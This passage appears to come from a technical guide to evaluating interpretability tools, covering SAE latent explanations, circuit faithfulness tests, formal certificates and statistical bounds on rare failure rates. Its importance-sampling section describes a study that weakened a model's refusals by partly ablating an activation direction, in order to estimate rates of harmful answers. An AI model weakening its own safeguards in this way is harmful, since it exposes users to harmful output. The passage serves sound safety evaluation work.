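The test excludes many of the latents that matter most for rare behavior. A latent had to fire in at least 15 passages in two million tokens and keep firing on at least 90% of its passages after the researchers shortened them. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled from the million-latent SAE met both conditions. To test a rarer latent, an evaluator would need to search more text for examples and keep longer passages.

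### Tracing a low score to its source

A low explanation score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that it has one that the explainer missed. A new description can fix only the second problem. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for telling the two apart, which sorts latents into one well-explained group and four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the evaluator sees | Source |
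|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | two latents divide one concept with no clear boundary | SAE |
| Noisy activation | the passages have nothing recognizable in common | SAE |
| Missed syntax | the passages share a symbol or word part that the descriptions leave out | explainer |
| Missed context | the passages share a topic or tone that the descriptions leave out | explainer |

The evaluator works in three stages. It first compares pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, because a badly split concept can look fine when someone reads each latent alone. It then checks whether the descriptions fit the passages, using descriptions from three different explainers, each with three scores. If the detection score is high and the fuzzing score is low, for example, the explainer probably identified the general subject but missed which tokens matter. In the third stage, the evaluator looks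 for the source of any mismatch.

Agreement between explainers is useful evidence, but all three can miss the same thing. Kim and colleagues therefore have the evaluator look for a pattern in the passages before reading any description. This makes it easier to notice something the explainers overlooked.

The example SAE has 16,384 latents, too many to read. The tool trains a classifier on the evaluator's judgments and uses it to label the remaining latents. It first suggests 20 or 30 typical cases to label by hand, then cases where the classifier is uncertain, and finally cases where several classifiers disagree. The classifier works from summary statistics, such as the explanation scores and how much the explainers agree, so it could easily label a rare failure with ordinary statistics "well-explained". The evaluator also reads only passages that activated the latent, so the tool should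 be used with a sensitivity test.

### What to read by hand

Anyone who publishes a claim about particular latents should read all of those latents, whatever their scores. For the rest of the dictionary, the evaluator needs two samples. The first is a random sample, to estimate how common failures are. It should include a set number of latents from each band of firing rates, because a simple random sample may contain too few latents that rarely fire. The second is a targeted sample, which is better for discovering new kinds of failure. It could include latents with low scores, latents whose scores change between draws, and latents for which explainers give conflicting explanations. The evaluator can't estimate the whole dictionary's failure rate from the targeted sample or from the cases that Kim and colleagues' tool selects.

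High-scoring latents belong in the targeted sample too, particularly those with low sensitivity. Nothing else would draw attention to them.

For each latent, it's important to read more than the strongest firings. Kim and colleagues use 20 passages, five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths, since a latent may have a clear meaning at the top and none lower down. The evaluator should add two kinds of passage that their tool does not show:

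- new passages that express the concept, to see whether the latent misses any
- passages on a related topic that do not express it, to see whether the description is too broad

For the latent on harmful requests, the second group might contain news reports about crimes. As in the human check by Tian and colleagues, the reader should not know which passages activated the latent. Mixing in some passages that activate unrelated latents helps show whether the reader is paying attention.

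### Testing a circuit on its worst inputs

A circuit is easier to test than a description because the full model's output serves as the right answer. If the circuit carries out the task, it should give the same output as the full model on every prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits this way and looked at the worst prompts as well as the mean.

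The first circuit, from GPT-2 small, predicts indirect objects. Given "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Tiffany". The second circuit predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the third completes a year so that an event ends after it began.

Researchers test a circuit with **resample ablation**, which replaces values outside the circuit instead of deleting them, because deletion would give the remaining components inputs unlike anything in training. The evaluator runs the model on the real prompt $x$ and on a second prompt $\tilde{x}$, called the corrupted input, which has the same form but different details. In a third run on $x$, connections in the circuit carry their usual values and all other connections carry values from $\tilde{x}$. For each connection outside the circuit, from component $X$ to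 component $Y$, the evaluator subtracts $X(x)$ from $Y$'s input and adds $X(\tilde{x})$. This works because each component adds its output to a running sum.

The evaluator then compares the full model's predictions $M(x)$ with the circuit's predictions $C(x, \tilde{x})$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\Vert\, C) = \sum_v M(x)_v \log \frac{M(x)_v}{C(x,\tilde{x})_v}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. Combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted inputs gave a million pairs for each circuit.

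| KL divergence | Indirect object | Python parameter | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Median | 5.12 | 3.66 | 2.07 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 6.66 | 3.77 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

The mean divergence for the indirect-object circuit is 5.15, which is high enough on its own to give a reader good reason to doubt the circuit. If the full model is nearly certain of a name, the divergence is about $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the circuit gives to that name, so a divergence of 5.15 corresponds to a probability of 0.6%. The tail is only slightly heavier than that of a normal distribution, with the 99th percentile 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

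The individual cases help show where the circuit fails. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although the prompts used eight objects equally often. The ten pairs contain only six different prompts, so this alone would be weak evidence. But when the researchers grouped all million pairs by object, kisses and necklaces again had especially large errors. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball, so romance is only part of the explanation.

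The other two circuits failed in different ways. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted input, which made the circuit predict the parameter "file" even when that word wasn't in the real prompt. For the year circuit, the circuit's most likely answer matched the full model's in all ten of the worst cases. A large divergence does not always mean a wrong answer, so the evaluator should record both the divergence and whether the most likely answers match.

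Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. In two of the ten worst pairs for indirect objects, the circuit's most likely word is the correct name, yet the divergence is above 13. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit must assign its most likely token a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that name, the divergence cannot be much above 11. The divergences and the listed answers may come from different runs, so the exact size of the errors is uncertain.

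### Choosing the corrupted input

The million pairs combined every prompt with every corrupted input, so the object and the place usually changed along with the names. The original tests of the indirect-object circuit changed only the names. All three circuits did much better when the corrupted inputs were matched as in the original tests.

| Circuit | Mean, mixed | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Maximum, matched |
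|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The matched test of the indirect-object circuit is a better example of an average that hides rare failures. A divergence of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the right name, and the maximum of 8.83 to about 0.01%. That maximum is 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5.6 in the mixed test. In all ten worst cases listed, the circuit's most likely answer was the giver of the object rather than the recipient. Eight of the ten involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

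uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prefer the mixed test. The published account of the circuit explains how the model finds the right name without mentioning objects or places, so changing them should not matter. This is a fair test of the claim that the circuit is a complete explanation. But someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names could reasonably hold everything else fixed. The mixed test also puts information about a different scene into the model, and some of the resulting errors may come from that conflict. In eight of the ten worst mixed cases, the circuit's most likely answer was "them", which is a natural ending for the corrupted input.

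An evaluator should report both tests, choose the corrupted inputs before seeing any results, and group the results by prompt. If 5% of pairs fail, the circuit could be failing on 5% of prompts with every corrupted input, or on every prompt with 5% of corrupted inputs. The first pattern suggests that the circuit lacks something needed for those prompts, while the second suggests that a few corrupted inputs are disruptive, as in the Python task. Grouping also helps the evaluator avoid overstating the evidence, since a million pairs built from 1,000 prompts are not a million independent tests. The researchers prove how many independent samples an evaluator needs to put an upper limit on a percentile.

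### Proving agreement over a range of inputs

Testing can miss the worst input, however many prompts the evaluator tries. For small networks, it is possible to prove that no input in a given range causes a large error. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits with such a proof, or certificate. For a model $f_G$ and a circuit $f_C$, the first kind guarantees that

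$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some chosen examples. Components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, in this case zero. To prove it, the researchers join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a program called a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs over the whole region.

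One experiment used small image classifiers of the kind found in verification competitions. It started with the full model and removed components one by one, as long as the remaining circuit still agreed with the full model. One version checked agreement on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof of agreement.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Agreement verified, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Time for proof |
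|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling method took less than a second, but the circuits it found often could not be verified even for inputs very close to the images used to find them. The proof-based method guaranteed 100% agreement, and its circuits were only slightly larger.

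A second kind of certificate covers the choice of corrupted input. The real input stays fixed, while the components outside the circuit can take any values they could have on inputs from the chosen region. The circuit must stay within $\delta$ of the model for all of these values. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their mean passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time.

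Even a certified circuit may not be the only one that matches the model. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The model combines several components with XOR, which cancels any value that appears twice, and always outputs $x_2$. One valid circuit has three components with the values $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a correct circuit with one component. Another valid circuit combines $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and shares no component with the one-component circuit. Both agree perfectly with the model, so agreement cannot show which one describes how the model works.

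### Proving that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a different result, about how circuits depend on the examples used to find them. Circuit discovery starts with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few of them can change the circuit. Their method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, finds a circuit from the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the components that appear in more than a share $\tau$ of these circuits, with $\tau$ set to 95% in the main image tests.

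The guarantee covers up to $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the original set of examples. A random subset avoids all $r$ changes with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so the changes can lower a component's share by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The component therefore keeps at least half the votes if

$$\tau - \left(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}$$

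With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. The researchers report guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger sets of examples, but these guarantees require deleting almost 99% of the examples each time.

The theorem in the paper states that the decision to include a component stays the same, which is a stronger claim than this argument supports. Suppose one particular photograph is present 40% of the time, and a component appears in every circuit when the photograph is present and in 92% of circuits when the photograph is absent. The component's overall share is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.92 = 95.2\%$, so the method includes it. Removing the photograph lowers the share to 92%, and the method no longer includes the component. The argument guarantees only, with 99.9% confidence, that the component would not switch from certified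 inclusion to certified exclusion.

This method works on larger models than the verifier can handle, including the image model ResNet-101 and GPT-2 small, but it does not guarantee that the circuit agrees with the model on any input. For images, Anani and colleagues measure how often a crocodile circuit outputs "crocodile" on images of crocodiles. A circuit that gave this output for every image would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, their circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%. The circuits may have isolated useful features, but they do not reproduce the model's behavior on those photographs.

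Neither certificate would have ruled out the failures on kisses and necklaces. The first covers small changes to the pixels of an image, which have no direct equivalent for words, and verifiers cannot yet handle large language models. The second could be valid for a circuit that fails on every prompt about a kiss. But for a task with a fixed template, an evaluator may be able to test every prompt. With 50 names, 8 places and 8 objects, there are $50 \times 49 \times 8 \times 8 = 156{,}800$ prompts, few enough to run all of them with a fixed set of corrupted inputs. That would find the exact worst case for those prompts and corrupted inputs, but a differently worded prompt could still be worse.

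## Estimating failure rates and percentiles from a limited sample

An evaluator who cannot run every input has to estimate the tail from a sample. A few formulas give upper bounds on the failure rate or a percentile without assuming anything about the tail's shape. They do assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the kind of inputs the tool will face, but in many evaluations the trials are not independent.

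### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a tool fails on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when many surgeons were reporting series of operations with no complications.

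Even one failure raises the bound considerably. The general version of the bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of finding $k$ failures or fewer. For large $n$ it is about $4.7/n$ after one failure, $7.8/n$ after three and $17/n$ after ten. The bound also depends on the chosen confidence level. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control policies trained by trial and error, about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Showing the same with 95% confidence takes 59 episodes.

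A published failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that readers also need the rounding rule, since a small number of failures may round to 0%.

A low upper bound is also weak evidence of improvement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how far a clean test should shift belief between two possible rates of harmful output. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts are 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the test barely distinguishes them. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take nearly 1,400 clean prompts.

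### Stopping when the result looks good

These bounds assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the evaluator repeats batches of 3,000 trials until one has no failures. Each batch has a 5% chance of having none, so the evaluator will eventually get such a batch and report a rate below 0.1%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If someone reads 1,000 latents and finds 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

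The new bound works like a series of bets against a claimed chance $u$. The tester's capital starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(u - z)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true chance is $u$ or more, the capital is not expected to grow, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A tester whose capital does reach 20 can therefore reject $u$ at any point. With $\lambda = 1$ and no failures, this takes about $3/u$ cases, the same as the rule of three. But a single new failure would then wipe out nearly all the capital, so Li and colleagues average over bets of different sizes. They also restart the betting at different times, because the true chance falls as testers discover more kinds of failure.

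On records of coding agents' work, the bound was tighter than a simple Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks at the data. It was even tighter than the uncorrected version, which is valid only for a fixed sample size.

### Upper bounds on percentiles

The largest error in a sample falls below the 99th percentile only if every error does. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 299$. The largest of 299 errors is therefore an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The same bound on the 99.9th percentile requires 2,995 errors. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, with errors above the percentile counted as failures.

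The largest error can be a very loose bound, because in one test out of 20 the largest of 299 lies above the 99.98th percentile. With more data, an evaluator can use a lower-ranked error instead. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general result for this. Let $x_p$ be the true percentile, with $p$ written as a fraction, and choose a small margin $\varepsilon$. Sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $m = \lceil (p+\varepsilon)\,n \rceil$. Then

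$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}(m - 1;\, n,\, p)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the chance of at most $m-1$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The reason is that the chosen error falls below $x_p$ only if at least $m$ of the errors do.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin $\varepsilon$ | Samples, exact formula | Samples, Chernoff bound | Samples, Hoeffding bound |
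|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |

Here the evaluator uses the sixth-largest of 1,049 errors, which lies above the 99.75th percentile in only one test out of 20. The last two columns come from standard approximations. Hoeffding's gives a sample size 57 times as large as necessary, so the exact formula is better, though it takes slightly more computation.

### Expected shortfall

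**Expected shortfall** measures the errors beyond a percentile. It is the mean error among the worst stated fraction of cases. If $x_{(1)}$ is the largest error, $x_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, the expected shortfall for the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} x_{(i)}$$

In an invented test of an SAE on 10,000 tokens, the normalized error on 9,900 of them averages 0.20 and reaches 0.60 at most. Of the other 100 tokens, 60 have an error of 0.7, 30 an error of 2, nine an error of 10 and one an error of 60. These 100 errors add up to 252, so the expected shortfall for the worst 1% is 2.52. A second SAE does equally well on the 9,900 tokens but has an error of 0.7 on each of the other 100.

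| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.223 | 0.205 |
| 99th percentile | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 2.52 | 0.70 |
| Maximum | 60 | 0.70 |

The means are close and the 99th percentiles are identical, but the first SAE's expected shortfall is 3.6 times the second's. The maximum also differs between the two SAEs, but it depends on one token and tends to rise as the sample grows, so maxima from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

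Expected shortfall is most useful when a larger error does more harm. It adds little when a failure is all or nothing, as when a monitor misses a dangerous conversation, because the failure rate already describes the problem.

Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than a percentile. The token with an error of 60 accounts for 24% of the first SAE's expected shortfall. If such tokens occur once in 10,000 on average, 37% of samples this size would contain none, and the estimate from those samples would be about 1.9. With two such tokens, it would be about 3.1. Calculating an upper bound requires either a limit on how large errors can get or a model of the tail, such as one from extreme value theory.

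### Tokens from the same document

Tokens from one document share a subject, a language and an author, so their errors are not independent. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each and finds no failures. Treating the tokens as independent gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/100,000, or 0.003%. But if failures affect whole documents, the test amounts to 100 trials and the bound is 3%. An evaluator who doesn't know how failures cluster should use the 3% bound.

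*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports a test that produced no false detections in 20 components. This gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Splitting the same components into 54 finer units would lower the bound to 5.4%. The protocol bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the 54-unit result as descriptive.

When the sample contains failures, the evaluator can get a confidence interval by resampling whole documents. With 100 documents, the evaluator draws 100 at random with replacement, pools all their tokens and recomputes the mean, percentile or expected shortfall. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. Resampling single tokens would make the interval too narrow. The method doesn't work when the sample has no failures, because every resample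 then has none and the interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero. It also doesn't work for the maximum, because no resample can contain an error larger than the largest one observed.

The million pairs in the circuit tests are not independent either, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as 1,000 samples. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, this gives 93.4% confidence, while a million independent pairs would give near certainty. They think 93.4% is an underestimate, which is plausible, but their proof doesn't cover pairs that share prompts.

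### False alarms and retests

Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of sound latents. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, it would flag about 328 even if every latent were sound. If it flags 400, roughly four in five are probably false alarms.

One remedy is a stricter threshold that limits each latent's test to a false alarm rate of 0.05/32,768, or about 1.5 in a million. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% however the tests are related, but it misses all but the clearest failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each latent, which is the chance that a sound latent would look at least this bad, and ranks the latents from smallest p-value to largest. The evaluator then finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.1\,k/32{,}768$ and flags the first $k$ latents. On average, at most 10% of the flags will be false, provided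 the tests are independent or positively related.

Retesting the flagged latents on fresh data is often simpler. If the second test also has a 1% false alarm rate, only about three of the 328 will fail again by chance.

A retest also corrects the size of a failure. The worst scores in a sample are partly bad luck, so they usually look milder the second time. If a score has reliability $\rho$, the expected result of a retest is roughly

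$$\text{mean} + \rho\,(\text{first score} - \text{mean})$$

In the detection test by van der Ben and colleagues on Pythia-160M, scores had a mean of about 0.62 and a reliability of 0.18, so a latent that scored 0.50 should score about 0.60 on a new draw of passages.

The evaluator needs new text to check a pattern. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit failures on kisses and necklaces also appeared, but those pairs included the ten cases that had suggested the pattern, so new prompts would be better evidence.

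### Small slices

Noise in small slices can dominate a ranking by mean error. Suppose 1,000 slices all have a true mean error of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between tokens. The worst slice will have a measured mean of about 0.23 with 1,000 tokens per slice, but about 0.51 with only ten. Setting a minimum slice size prevents this but also removes rare inputs from the ranking. The evaluator should instead collect more examples of any small slice that looks bad.

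The rule of three also applies within a slice, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains for patients grouped by age or gender. The calculation must use the number of trials in that slice. If 60 of 3,000 failure-free trials were in Korean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% for Korean, even though it is 0.1% overall.

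Averaging such bounds across slices makes the overall bound too pessimistic. If the 3,000 trials consist of 50 equal slices of 60, each slice has a bound of 5%, so the average is also 5%, which is 50 times the bound from the pooled trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as compounded pessimism. To bound the overall rate, the evaluator should pool the trials first.

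### Importance sampling

Plain sampling requires many samples when failures are rare. Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of 10% of the true rate takes about 100 failures, or a million samples if the rate is one in 10,000. With far fewer than 10,000 samples, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Yet much rarer failures can matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behavior that occurs in one in a million messages would occur thousands of times daily.

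**Importance sampling** draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an output under the original model, $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ samples is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

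The ratio $p/q$ is the sample's weight, so an output that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely counts a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models answer harmful requests. It began with plain sampling on 313 requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

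Their proposal was the same model, made less likely to refuse by partly removing one direction from its activations. To keep the proposal close to the original, they could blend the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

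The comparison is weaker for the rarest answers, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. At a true probability of one in 10,000, this rule would exclude 37% of requests, and the plain estimates for the rest would be about 58% too high on average. Some of the importance sampling estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to the model Phi-4, are far too small to check with plain sampling.

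A proposal can also produce many failures and still give a bad estimate. Suppose a model has two harmful answers, A with probability 0.00001 and B with probability 0.00009, for a total of 0.0001. In both proposals below, about half of samples are harmful.

| | Good proposal | Bad proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of A | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
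| Weight of B | 0.0002 | 0.9 |
| Typical estimate from 500 samples | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

With the bad proposal, B is absent from 95% of 500-sample tests, and the estimate is then about ten times too low. If B appears once, the estimate is about 18 times too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu})}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

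Here $\mu$ is the true probability, $r$ is the share of the proposal's samples that are failures, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. The good proposal amplifies both answers equally, so $\chi^2$ is zero and the standard error is 4.5% of the true value. The bad proposal's standard error is about 400%, hardly better than the 447% from plain sampling. The evaluator usually gets no warning, because when B is absent from the sample, all the observed failures have the same weight. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers unseen failures.

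Their own method trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples, the 95th percentile of the estimates' error still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

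Searching for rare inputs instead of rare outputs has a similar weakness. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, so it estimates their probability as zero. They also argue that the best estimator depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate can be better than a more accurate one.

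Liu and colleagues' method needs no proposal. It generates many answers in parallel from the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If one answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy gets 0.001. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average.

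An evaluator of an SAE can use the simplest form of importance sampling by choosing which documents to test. Suppose the SAE seems likely to fail on documents containing malware, which make up 1% of the text. The evaluator tests 500 malware documents and 500 ordinary ones, and finds five failures, all on malware. The weighted estimate is $0.01 \times 5/500$, or 0.01% of all documents. But 500 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate on ordinary documents is below 0.6%, and those documents are 99% of the text. The overall rate could therefore be about 60 times the estimate, and narrowing that range requires testing more ordinary documents.

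## Extrapolating to rarer failures with extreme value theory

A test on 100,000 tokens will probably contain no example of an error that occurs once in a million tokens. The percentile bounds cannot cover errors this rare either, because they involve no assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, provides such an assumption. Builders of oil rigs have the same problem when they plan for a wave higher than any on record.

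Fitting an extreme value model to an SAE's reconstruction errors is still a proposal, and no published study seems to have done it as of December 2026. The closest uses of the theory have other purposes. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) uses it to work out how similar two random dictionaries would look by chance. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) fits tail models to distances between an image classifier's internal activations, so that the classifier can decline to label images unlike its training data. The SAE figures in this section are therefore invented, and the evidence about how well extrapolation works comes from language models and image classifiers.

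### The two limit theorems

Both theorems concern independent draws from one distribution. The first is about block maxima. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ values. If its distribution settles into a fixed shape as $n$ grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that shape must belong to one family:

$$P\!\left(\frac{M_n - b_n}{a_n} \le x\right) \to \exp\!\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $b_n$ is the shift, $a_n$ is the rescaling, and $\xi$ is the tail index, which determines how slowly the tail thins out. The theorem plays the same role for maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages. To use it, an evaluator divides the data into blocks, keeps the largest value in each block, and fits the formula to those values.

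The second theorem is about exceedances, the values above a high threshold $u$. For most distributions, the amount by which a value $X$ exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and $\xi$ is the same tail index as in the first theorem.

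If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy. At $\xi = 0.5$, for example, errors far out in the tail become about a quarter as common each time their size doubles. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ and the tail decays exponentially. If $\xi$ is negative, no value can exceed $u - \sigma/\xi$.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) states that the large majority of well-known distributions meet the theorems' conditions. But both theorems are limit results, and neither specifies how high a threshold or how large a block is enough.

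Thresholds usually make better use of the data than blocks do. If one block contains the three largest errors in the sample, the block method keeps only the largest. Atienza and colleagues also found that block maxima were sensitive to the number and size of the blocks, so they used a threshold instead. Blocks make more sense when the data come in natural groups. For example, an evaluator who cares about whole documents could take the largest error in each one.

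### A threshold analysis of token errors

Suppose an evaluator measures an SAE's normalized error on 100,000 tokens, each from a different document so that the errors are roughly independent.

The first step is to choose the threshold. If 1% of 100,000 tokens have a normalized error above 1.0, setting the threshold there gives 1,000 exceedances. A lower threshold would give more, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the Pareto formula may not describe the tail if the threshold is too low. A higher threshold would make the formula more accurate but leave less data to fit it. Precision depends on the number of exceedances, not the size of the whole sample. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, note that error bounds in this field typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of extreme values kept, and that many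 analyses leave out the bias from a threshold that is too low.

The second step is to find the $\xi$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed exceedances most probable. Suppose the answer is $\xi = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The standard error of the tail index is approximately

$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1.3}{\sqrt{1{,}000}} \approx 0.041$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.38.

The third step is to check the fit. A goodness-of-fit test compares the exceedances with the fitted curve. The evaluator should also refit with higher thresholds. If the Pareto formula holds above $u$, it also holds above any higher threshold $v$, with the same tail index and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(v-u)$. At a threshold of 2.0, the tail index should still be 0.3 and the scale should be 0.8. Only about 209 of the 1,000 exceedances are above 2.0, so the standard error of the tail index rises to 0.09, and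 a new estimate of 0.2 or 0.4 would not be worrying. A steady climb in the estimate from one threshold to the next would suggest a poor fit.

The fourth step is to calculate the level that errors exceed once in $N$ tokens on average, known as the return level. If a share $\zeta$ of tokens exceeds the threshold, the share that exceeds some higher level $x$ is $\zeta$ times the Pareto formula at $y = x - u$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ and solving for $x$ gives

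$$x_N = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(N\zeta)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

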